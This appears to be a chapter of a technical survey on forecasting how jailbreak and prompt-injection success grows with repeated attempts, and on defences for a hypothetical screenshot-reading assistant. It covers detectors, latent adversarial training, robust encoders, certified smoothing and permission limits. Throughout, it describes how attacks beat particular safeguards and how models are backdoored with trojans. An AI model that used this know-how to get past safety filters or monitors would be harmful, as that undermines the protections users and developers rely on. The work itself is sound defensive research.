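VentureBeat reports that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success had risen to 78.6%. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, at least one would succeed 86% of the time within ten attempts and almost always within 200. The observed rate was lower, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

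*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains how this produces a power law. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and $N$ is the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many requests shrinks more slowly, because attacks on easy requests succeed early and the remaining failures are mostly on hard ones. The average follows a power law only if the test contains very hard requests in the right proportions.

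A test with just two requests shows what happens when it doesn't. Say an attempt works 10% of the time on the easy request and 0.1% of the time on the hard one:

| Attempts | Easy request (%) | Hard request (%) | Average (%) | Power law fitted to first two rows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63 | 82 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |

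After 100 attempts only the hard request is left, and the average success rate rises faster than the power law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this in real data from Llama 3 8B, where success rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts.

A good forecast depends on the requests for which every attempt has failed so far. A naive method treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The paper uses 100 attempts per request to forecast the result of 1,000. Over 12 combinations of attack,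 model and judge, its average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method.

The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt may defend against the wrong one first.

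### The physical trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law at all. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps and need a random kick of heat to get over a barrier. For a language model, the trap is refusal. Each request has a baseline barrier $\alpha$, and each random variation of the request adds a second barrier $\eta$. The chance that one answer is harmful is

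$$p = e^{-\alpha-\eta/T},$$

capped at 1, where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. With $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 1$, a variation with $\eta = 1$ succeeds 5% of the time and one with $\eta = 5$ about 0.1% of the time.

Five numbers describe a model under a given attack: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of requests' susceptibility to variation, and the correlation between baseline and susceptibility. If the attacker takes one answer per variation, each request can be described by a single effective barrier $E$, and success takes about $e^E$ tries on average. These barriers roughly follow a bell curve, which contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as attackers continue.

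Biroli fitted the five numbers to 100 variations of each of 400 requests, with 300 answers per variation, and then ran a separate attack with 10,000 variations. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent for the share of requests still unbroken rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. The trap model predicted a rise from 0.13 to 0.63, while the exponent from a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts stayed between 0.13 and 0.28. No single request dominated the average in this range, so the small number of requests can't explain the rise. A rising exponent would also help explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success was high.

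Testing on a small set of requests can also make attack success appear to grow exponentially. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that prompt injection can change slow, polynomial growth in success into exponential growth. Growth in Biroli's data also became exponential, but only after attacks had succeeded on nearly every request and the hardest one dominated the average, as in the table of two requests. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the change came earlier when the subset was smaller. This doesn't show that a small test produced the pattern in Halder and colleagues' experiments, which used a different attack.

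The trap model's long-range forecasts were also more accurate. From data on 100 attempts, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, depending on the AI model and the judge, compared with 1.3 to 2 for the Beta method and 1.4 to 20 for a power law. Some of this advantage has little practical value. On the smaller Qwen model with the more lenient judge, the trap and Beta forecasts were equally accurate until fewer than one request in 1,000 was expected to remain unbroken.

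The judge had a larger effect than the choice of curve. Biroli had two automated judges score the same answers from that smaller model. The typical request needed about 22 attempts by the lenient judge's labels and about 690 by the strict judge's. A check by hand found that 14% of the answers flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the strict one. False alarms add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1.4% of the answers to a request, there is a 76% chance that the request will count as broken within 100 attempts, even if the model refuses every time. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by checking every flagged answer themselves.

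Biroli's evidence comes from text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from tests that added noise directly to the models' input vectors, which requires white-box access. Results from a smaller test that randomly changed typed characters also fit Biroli's model. No test used images or audio, and Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks that use each failed attempt to improve the next, such as GCG.

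### Which forecasts survive

All three curves can pass through the developer's two measurements, 20% at 100 attempts and 45% at 1,000. They then diverge:

| Curve | Forecast for 10,000 attempts (%) | The same, if the 45% was really 40% (%) | Attempts needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 62 | 55 | 35 million |
| Power law | 67 | 59 | 780,000 |
| Trap model | 73 | 63 | 80,000 |

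Despite the dispute, the forecast for 10,000 attempts is still reasonably useful. The developer can expect the attack to succeed on somewhere between half and three quarters of requests, which is enough to conclude that a filter that looked acceptable after 100 attempts is inadequate. The developer can't rely on the estimates of how many attempts are needed to reach 90%, because they differ by a factor of more than 400. The developer also can't treat $b$ as a fixed property of the assistant and use it to compare products tested with different numbers of attempts.

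The developer can also influence $N$. If the assistant blocks an account after 100 failed attempts, the success rate stays at 20% for an attacker with one account, but returns to 45% for an attacker with ten. When an attack works within a few attempts, such a limit helps less and there is little left to forecast. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that an attack using simulated conversations succeeded within ten attempts on every request for one small model, and on 96% for a larger one.

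Attempts also need a consistent definition. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many comparisons keep each attack's original search settings, so one attack may call the model far more often than another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a subtler mistake of their own in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model set to give almost the same answer each time, which amounted to repeating one attempt. They now recommend counting how many answers differ.

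### Forecasting the rarest failures

A developer may also want to know what will happen when a million people use a product that showed no failures in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from how close the test queries came to producing a failure. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still have a probability of one in 10,000.

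Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues converted each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extending the line gives the probability expected for the worst query in a much larger sample.

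Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 for the worst query in 10,000, or about 0.6%, and once more gives 3.89 for the worst in 100,000, or about 2%. The forecast for the screenshot assistant uses the same arithmetic, but here the numbers from 100 to 100,000 count different queries instead of repeated attempts at one request.

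Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions asking Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability of getting a harmful answer would exceed one half.

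Large numbers of queries that rarely succeed can be dangerous, as well as the single worst query. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single query reliably produces one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory, but estimates each query's risk with a method that takes less compute.

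The forecast relies on only ten scores, so a different sample can change it considerably. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, the method also assumes that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. It can forecast the worst of 90,000 questions written the same way, but not the effect of a new way of asking.

### One curve for each attack and product

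Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that one attack's curve can badly mislead a developer about another attack. They tested SAGE, a defence that makes a model assess each request before answering it. A hundred attempts with random character changes succeeded on at most 3% of requests on any of three models. When they instead rewrote the request in another published form, 100 attempts succeeded on 67% of requests on one model, and on 22% and 15% on the others. A single attempt with that form had worked less than 5% of the time. On the first model, 24% of requests led to answers with usefully specific detail, so the 67% includes many weak successes.

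Combining two known attacks can also shift a curve. Using typed variations alone, Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they also put a long series of examples of compliance before each request, they needed 274 attempts to reach the same rate. The examples alone worked on only 6.3% of requests.

Success rates also depend on the product in which the model is used. According to VentureBeat, an attack that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, a success rate above about 1.5% per attempt is unlikely for the same attack, but a lower rate remains possible. Willison (2026) says that even 6,000 failed attempts, in another case, give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

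Outsiders often can't draw even one curve. VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic had published prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, which is compatible with any value of $b$.

### Counting new families

A forecast of new attack families would need a different kind of data, such as the rate at which they appear. Suppose the developer finds that four new families have worked against similar assistants in the past two years. If new families appear independently at a constant rate of two a year, the chance of at least one in the next six months is $1-e^{-1}$, or about 63%.

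The calculation is easy, but it depends on a count of attack families that is hard to trust. *RedDarwin* (2026) lists ten attack methods discovered by an automated search and notes that several work by changing the intermediate problem the model has to solve, so one analyst might count ten families and another only one or two. The count also depends on what researchers choose to study. They have studied audio far less than images, so a sudden rise in audio families might only mean that more people had started looking. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant as AI agents take over more of the search and developers keep adding features.

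A developer could use its own attack records to estimate how likely the next attack is to be of a type it hasn't seen. Under a method Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised in the 1940s, this probability is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of attacks recorded. If the developer has logged 200 attacks and six types appear only once, about 3% of the next attacks should be of types missing from the log. The estimate works only while attackers keep drawing on the same mix of methods, so it would no longer be valid once the assistant started accepting voice messages.

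The developer could still test whether such counts are useful by fixing the definition of a family in advance, recording how many people were searching, and using the figures up to one year to predict the next year's. If the predictions held up, they would help the developer decide how much to spend on limiting the damage from an attack that gets through. But the developer could not use them to predict how the next family would work or how often it would succeed against the assistant.

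## Defences designed to hold against unseen attacks

Developers can build defences without knowing how the next attack will work, but each defence relies on an assumption. It may assume that attacks shift the model's internal state by a limited amount, that harmless inputs produce similar internal states, or that attackers change pixels only slightly. Some designs assume almost nothing about the input and limit what the system can do with it. An attack that violates a defence's assumption may get through, even if the defence scored well in tests.

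### Perturbing the model's internal state

Ordinary adversarial training alters inputs, so somebody has to decide which alterations to train on. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the numbers inside the model instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x_i$ into an internal vector, and the second part, $g$, turns that vector into an output. An adversary adds a change $\delta_i$ to the vector, and training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to keep the output close to the right answer $y_i$ under the worst change:

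$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change.

A hypothetical model has one internal number and refuses a request whenever that number is above zero. A harmful request sets the number to 3. An adversary who can move the number by up to 4 pushes it to −1, and the model complies. Training then adjusts the weights until the same request sets the number above 4. After that, no attack that moves the number by 4 or less can make the model comply with it, whether the attack uses a picture, a recording or clever wording.

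The same argument works for vectors. Let $T(x)$ be all the versions of $x$ that some new attack can produce. If their internal vectors all lie within $\epsilon$ of the original's, then

$$\max_{x'\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}(g(f(x')),y)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta),y).$$

A new attack that stays within $\epsilon$, the limit on the size of the change used in training, can do no more damage than the worst change the training adversary could make. But real training only approximates that worst change, and it's hard to know which attacks stay within $\epsilon$. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose or interpret the size of the change.

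They tested LAT on unfamiliar attacks and on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model during training and later set off by a trigger. For the image test, they planted eight trojans in a classifier, then trained it further on clean pictures using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random internal changes. They tested the resulting models on 18 attacks that they had not used in training, taken from the suite by Kaufmann and colleagues. LAT produced all the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy on attacked ones.

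The methods were compared by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. LAT improved this area 68% more than adversarial training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. In a test with a text classifier, it was about 1% for both attacks and trojans.

Some of the training made unfamiliar failures worse. Adversarial training on small pixel changes left most saved versions of the image classifier less robust to the 18 attacks than before. Casper and colleagues also planted the same eight trojans in the chat model Llama-2-7B in two experiments with different datasets. LAT removed the trojans better than adversarial training in one experiment and worse in the other. In some settings, all three methods, including training with random changes, made the trojans more entrenched.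 A developer who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't notice, because tests without the trigger would look normal.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose ones that gave good performance on both clean and attacked inputs. A developer has to make that choice using known attacks, so the defence still depends partly on a list of them.

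These experiments did not include jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues later gave the adversary a specific aim. As *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes their method, each training example comes with a harmless answer and a harmful one. Let $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss measured against the harmless answer and $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ the loss measured against the harmful one, both after the internal change $\delta$. A low loss means that the model is likely to give that answer. The objective is then

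$$\min_\theta\,\max_\delta\,\big[\ell_{\text{safe}}-\ell_{\text{harm}}\big].$$

The adversary makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training does the reverse. In that paper's version, the adversary changes the vectors at the input and at three deeper layers, by a total of less than 6. A developer can't tell from this limit which pictures or recordings it covers.

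Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that this training covers too narrow a range of bad behaviour. Training against a fixed harmful answer teaches the model to resist that kind of answer, but real jailbreaks also produce role-play, hypothetical stories, computer code and answers in other languages. A related method, which removes the direction in the model's internal space associated with refusal, mostly produces plain compliance.

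Their alternative searches for several internal changes at once and favours those with large and different effects. The average effects $c_1,\dots,c_K$ form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For two effects of length 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The adversary therefore gains more by finding a second way to make the model misbehave than by repeating the first. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these changes and to answer harmless ones as before.

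Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without excessive refusals. They tested seven types of text attack but no images or sound, so the results don't show whether LAT protects multimodal models. It might suit them well, since the same layers process vectors from pictures and from words.

The bigger problem for the screenshot assistant is that LAT needs a correct response to train toward. The model should refuse a request to build a weapon however it arrives, but whether it should follow "forward this email to Sam" depends on whether the user typed the sentence or a stranger put it on the screen. Training a model to refuse harmful content doesn't teach it to tell these two sources apart.

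### Learning what harmless inputs look like

A detector can learn what normal inputs look like and flag anything unusual. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, trained without any attacks. A later version, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), expands the tests.

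The detector reads the model's internal state as the model processes a picture and a question. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. It learns from 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful requests, none of them disguised as a jailbreak.
2. The detector keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on separate examples, and puts their probabilities in a list.
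3. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses the list and then reconstructs it, learns from 320 safe inputs only. If it reconstructs a new input's list badly, the detector flags the input.

This works because a jailbreak that fools the model's final output can still leave traces in earlier layers. On average, the probabilities for attacked inputs lay between those for safe and openly harmful ones.

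The table gives the later version's results on three models. AUROC is the chance that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the range, from the worst model to the best, of the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of harmless inputs.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM | Caught at 1% false alarms (%) |
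|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES (constructed pictures with pixel changes) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 98–100 |
| VAJM (Qi and colleagues' optimised image) | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 80–100 |
| FC-Attack (flowcharts) | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 48–100 |
| UMK (optimised image and text) | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 22–90 |
| JOOD (inputs transformed to look unfamiliar) | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.968 | 44–82 |
| MML (request hidden in a puzzle across image and text) | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0 |

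At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught no MML attacks on any of the three models, despite a high AUROC of 0.965. To see how this can happen, suppose every attack scores higher than 96 of 100 harmless inputs but lower than the other four. The AUROC is then 0.96. But a 1% false alarm rate allows only one harmless input to be flagged, so the developer has to set the threshold above the scores of the other 99, and every attack falls below it.

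The detector does much better with a looser threshold. It caught most MML attacks when Liang and colleagues set the threshold to flag about a tenth of harmless inputs. But at that setting, a screenshot assistant handling 1,000 harmless screenshots a day would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 10.

GradSafe, an older detector that examines the model's gradients, had almost the opposite weakness. Its AUROC against MML was at least 0.98 on all three models, but against UMK it fell to 0.03 on LLaVA, meaning it almost always rated the attack as safer than a harmless input. Running both detectors might cover more attacks, but it would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

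The scores also depend on which harmless inputs are used in the test. In the earlier version, average AUROC was 0.9999 on each model when the harmless inputs came from a collection called SEED-Bench. With the same attacks but harmless inputs from another collection, MM-Vet2, the averages fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the worst single result was 0.891. MM-Vet2 contains more complex tasks, and the detector rated one harmless request, to write code that draws a similar figure, as more suspicious than an MML attack.

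A developer would therefore have to test the detector on real screenshots from the assistant's users. Many would show emails asking someone to do something, which is also what a prompt injection looks like. The detector's definition of "unsafe" is based on openly harmful requests, and a planted instruction to forward an invoice may not resemble them.

None of the six attacks was aimed at the detector. VAJM and UMK optimise an image to change the model's output, without trying to keep the model's internal state looking normal. An attacker with white-box access could do both at once, since the detector's parts have gradients too. Both versions of the paper acknowledge that the tests can't anticipate attacks that manipulate internal representations. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them, so the scores in the table are best read as results against attackers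 who don't know about the detector.

The detector is at least fast, taking 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input. Fitting its two parts takes about 14 seconds, far less than retraining the model after release.

### Hardening the encoder

Many image attacks work by distorting the vision encoder's output, so another defence is to make the encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes. The defender can do this without knowing what the attacker wants the model to say, but the defence depends on a limit to how much the attacker can change the picture.

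Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put several encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and attacked it with full access to its weights and gradients. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most four brightness levels out of 255 in some tests and eight in others.

Earlier defences such as FARE trained CLIP, LLaVA's usual encoder, on attacked pictures while keeping its output close to the original encoder's. Developers could then swap it into an existing model without retraining the rest, but keeping the output close also limited how robust the encoder could become. Malik and colleagues instead used encoders trained on attacked pictures and their captions on a very large scale, and retrained LLaVA to work with them.

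The table shows average results on clean pictures and under the strongest general attack, at eight levels. The caption score measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions, and it can exceed 100.

| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions right, clean (%) | Questions right, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
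| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked pictures | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The robust encoder reduces performance on clean pictures only slightly and helps a lot under attack, but the attack still halves the number of correct answers. Training on attacked pictures helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered the caption score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score on attacked pictures at zero. The training worked best when it adjusted only the connector and the language model and kept the robust encoder unchanged.

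Some protection carried over to attacks with different goals. The robust models produced much less toxic text when attackers paired optimised images with harmful requests, although their training had not included jailbreaks. They also resisted attempts to force a particular caption, which almost always succeeded against ordinary CLIP.

For the screenshot assistant, the loss of reading ability matters more than the averages suggest. On TextVQA, a test of questions about text in pictures, LLaVA got 42.9% right with ordinary CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with the robust encoder from the table. A larger robust encoder nearly removed the loss on clean pictures, scoring 42.3%, but got only 17.8% right under the strongest attack.

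The attacks in these tests all stay within the pixel budget, so the tests don't cover readable text placed in an image. Black letters differ from a white background by 255 levels, about 32 times the larger budget. A more robust encoder may even make this attack more reliable, because it reads the planted sentence accurately despite noise or compression, which is a success by the tests' standard. A small pixel budget also excludes image-scaling attacks, which can make changes of any size to the few pixels that remain after the image is shrunk. An image encoder also offers no protection against attacks delivered through audio.

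Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that needs less computation, for models that use ordinary CLIP. They added random noise to each picture before the model saw it, which raised performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models. Performance on clean pictures fell only a little. The noise seems to push an attacked picture's vector back towards that of the original, since the similarity between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence held against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but not against one who knew the whole system and adapted the attack to it.

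### Proving that small changes can't matter

Unlike these tests, which only measure robustness, certified robustness proves that no change within a set specified by the developer can alter the model's answer for a particular input. The proof holds however the attacker finds the change, so it also covers attack methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as their changes stay within the set.

A common method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of noisy copies get the same label, where $p$ is more than half. Then the label can't change unless the total change to the picture exceeds

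$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. The system estimates $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, an L2 distance of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even this one-pixel change. A change of size $R$ spread evenly over the 2.4 million values of an 896 × 896 screenshot alters each value by about a twentieth of a brightness level. Malik and colleagues' larger budget would allow an L2 distance of about 49 on a picture that size, about 150 times $R$.

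A larger certificate needs more noise. Covering one pixel's change from black to white at the same $p$ would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.35, which is more than the whole range from black to white and would make a screenshot unreadable. The method also has to run the model many times per picture, often thousands. It suits fixed labels better than free text, where many different answers can be equally good.

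The developer could still certify a narrow decision, such as whether a small image contains a company's logo. But it would be a mistake to present the result as a general guarantee against altered images. The certificate would not cover planted text, a new voice channel or a false sentence in an email.

### Limiting what untrusted input can trigger

A guarantee that covers every kind of input has to come from outside the model. The developer can assume an attacker controls whatever the model concludes from a screenshot, and restrict what the system may do with that conclusion.

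Suppose a user types, "Email Priya the total on this invoice." Before any model sees the invoice, the system turns the request into a plan to read one amount and send it to Priya's address from the contact list. A model without access to tools then reads the invoice and can return only a number. Ordinary software checks that the output is a number and emails it to Priya.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can still make the number wrong, but it can't change the recipient, attach a file or send a second email. This is true whether the instruction consists of readable words, faint pixel changes or something nobody has thought of. The guarantee depends on the software working properly and on the request coming from the user, but not on the model recognising an attack.

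Fixing the plan in advance makes the system less flexible. If the user writes, "Do whatever my landlord asks for in this email", the system can't make the plan without reading the email. It can refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or let the email determine its actions and give up the guarantee. People use assistants largely for requests like this one, so a developer who insists on fixed plans will lose some users to less careful competitors.

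The guarantee also weakens when the model can return more than a number. If the user asks for a summary of a web page to send to Priya, the field has to hold free text, where an attacker can put lies or a link to a fraudulent site. The email still goes only to Priya, but she may believe what it says.

*SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences for multimodal models, describes such restrictions as limits on bandwidth. It measures bandwidth by the entropy of the actions the system allows, roughly the number of yes-or-no choices left open. If the assistant can write to any of 1,024 addresses, the choice of recipient carries 10 bits. With four approved addresses, it carries 2, and if the user has already named the recipient, it carries none. Bandwidth is useful for seeing what a restriction does, but it doesn't measure harm. A 2-bit choice among four approved contacts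 is enough for a serious leak if one of them now works for a competitor.

### Fifteen defences compared

Sun and colleagues argue that system-level limits are better than defences inside the model, and they support this with a formula borrowed from communications engineering. They take the capacity for harm to be

$$C=B\log_2(1+\gamma),$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth open to the attacker and $\gamma$ is the attack's strength relative to noise. With $B=1$ and $\gamma=1{,}023$, the capacity is 10. Halving $\gamma$ by cleaning up the input lowers it only to about 9, while halving $B$ lowers it to 5. The stronger the attack, the larger this difference becomes.

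The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows from the choice of formula. The survey doesn't show that harm from real attacks grows with the logarithm of their strength. The formula's most reliable prediction is that a system with no way to act can do no harm through its actions, which is obvious without a theorem.

The survey's tests of 15 defences provide more direct evidence. The table shows the best results for several kinds of attack.

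| Attack | Best defence tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated changes to pixels and text | JPEG compression and a grammar checker | Accuracy at matching images and text rose from 6.6% to about 50% |
| Optimised jailbreak images | Image clean-up and an output filter | At most 2.5% of attacks succeeded |
| Harmful text written in an image | Text recognition and an output filter | About 8% succeeded |
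| Poisoned training data | Check that captions match pictures | 77.2% caught, 19% false alarms |
| Prompt injection in text | DataSentinel, a trained detector | 100% caught, 1% false alarms |

Adding a filter outside the model clearly helped. Cleaning up jailbreak images worked less well as the pixel changes grew, but cleaning combined with a filter kept working. Text recognition alone was only a partial defence against text in images.

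But the defences that the survey calls system-level are mostly filters and detectors. DataSentinel is a trained model, and a filter that judges outputs can make mistakes like any other classifier. These tests don't measure what happens when a system removes a permission or sets its plan in advance. Sun and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which divides a system into parts with few privileges and narrow connections, but they don't test it. So the comparison supports using several layers of defence, but the case for limiting permissions rests on reasoning about how such designs work.

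The table also shows the best defence for each attack, but the researchers identified it after seeing how all the defences performed, whereas somebody preparing for an unknown attack has to choose beforehand. One check for poisoned data, based on the similarity between pictures as measured by an image model, caught every sample from one attack and only 26% from another, so a developer who had tested it only on the first attack would have thought it perfect.

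Some of the filters would also be unusable in practice. A language model used as a filter cut successful prompt injections to nearly zero but raised false alarms on 69% of harmless inputs. The task was to detect spam text messages, and ordinary messages often contain instructions, such as requests to call back. The screenshot assistant would have the same problem with ordinary email. Another method, which counted the tasks in each input, still had a false alarm rate of 33%.

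Sun and colleagues propose a circuit breaker as a last resort. It shuts the system down when too many recent answers to high-risk requests are harmful. If the limit is 5% of the last 100 such answers, four harmful ones can get through without triggering it. Four rude replies may be acceptable, but a single email can leak a company's accounts. An attacker could also trigger the breaker to put the assistant out of service.

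### Putting the layers together

Fixed plans and approved recipients protect the screenshot assistant's outgoing mail but not its replies. The safety of those replies still depends on the encoder, the model's training and the detectors, all of which can fail without anyone noticing.

Those layers are also less independent than they look. If a detector and an output filter each miss 20% of attacks, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same attacks. An attacker who can test against both will look for attacks that both miss. Changing one layer can also disrupt another. Liang and colleagues' detector learns from one model's internal states, so the developer would probably have to refit it and choose a new threshold after latent adversarial training or a change of encoder.

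## What a test can show about attacks not yet invented

Before launch, the developer of the screenshot assistant gives the finished system to testers. They plant instructions in 300 screenshots, and the assistant never sends private mail to a stranger. The test shows this only for those 300 screenshots, which isn't enough for the developer to tell customers, as it would like to, that the assistant is secure.

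### Why a success rate is only a lower bound

The reasoning takes four steps:

1. A system is secure only if the best possible attack on it fails, so a claim of security covers every attack that the threat model allows.
2. A test tries some of those attacks.
3. The best attack may be one that nobody tried.
4. So the highest success rate in the test is a lower bound on the true risk, which may be much higher.

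Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the quantity that a defender would like to know. Let $I(a,x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ makes the system misbehave on task $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks that the threat model allows, and $T$ the ones in the test. Then

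$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in T} I(a,x)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} I(a,x)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the risk from an attacker who always picks the best attack for the task. Adding attacks to the test can raise the left-hand side but never lowers the right-hand side.

Even a thorough test can greatly underestimate how often a stronger attack would succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared its own automated attack with four earlier adaptive attacks on AI agents, giving each the same number of trial runs. The best earlier attack succeeded 5.7% of the time against DataFilter, which removes planted instructions from incoming text, and 5.1% against Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, so the two defences looked about equally good. The new attack succeeded 33.4% of the time against DataFilter and 7.7% against Progent. The 7.7% is also only a lower bound on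 what the best possible attack could achieve against Progent.

These conclusions hold only if the attacks counted as successes really worked. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether images made to fool one classifier also fool others. The strongest attack fooled the other classifiers 71.9% of the time when each pixel value could change by up to 16 brightness levels, and 14.3% of the time when the limit was four. They argue that part of the higher rate comes from large changes spoiling the image, which would reduce any model's accuracy. Judging too leniently whether an attack succeeded can also inflate success rates, so testers need to set the attack limits and scoring rules before they start.

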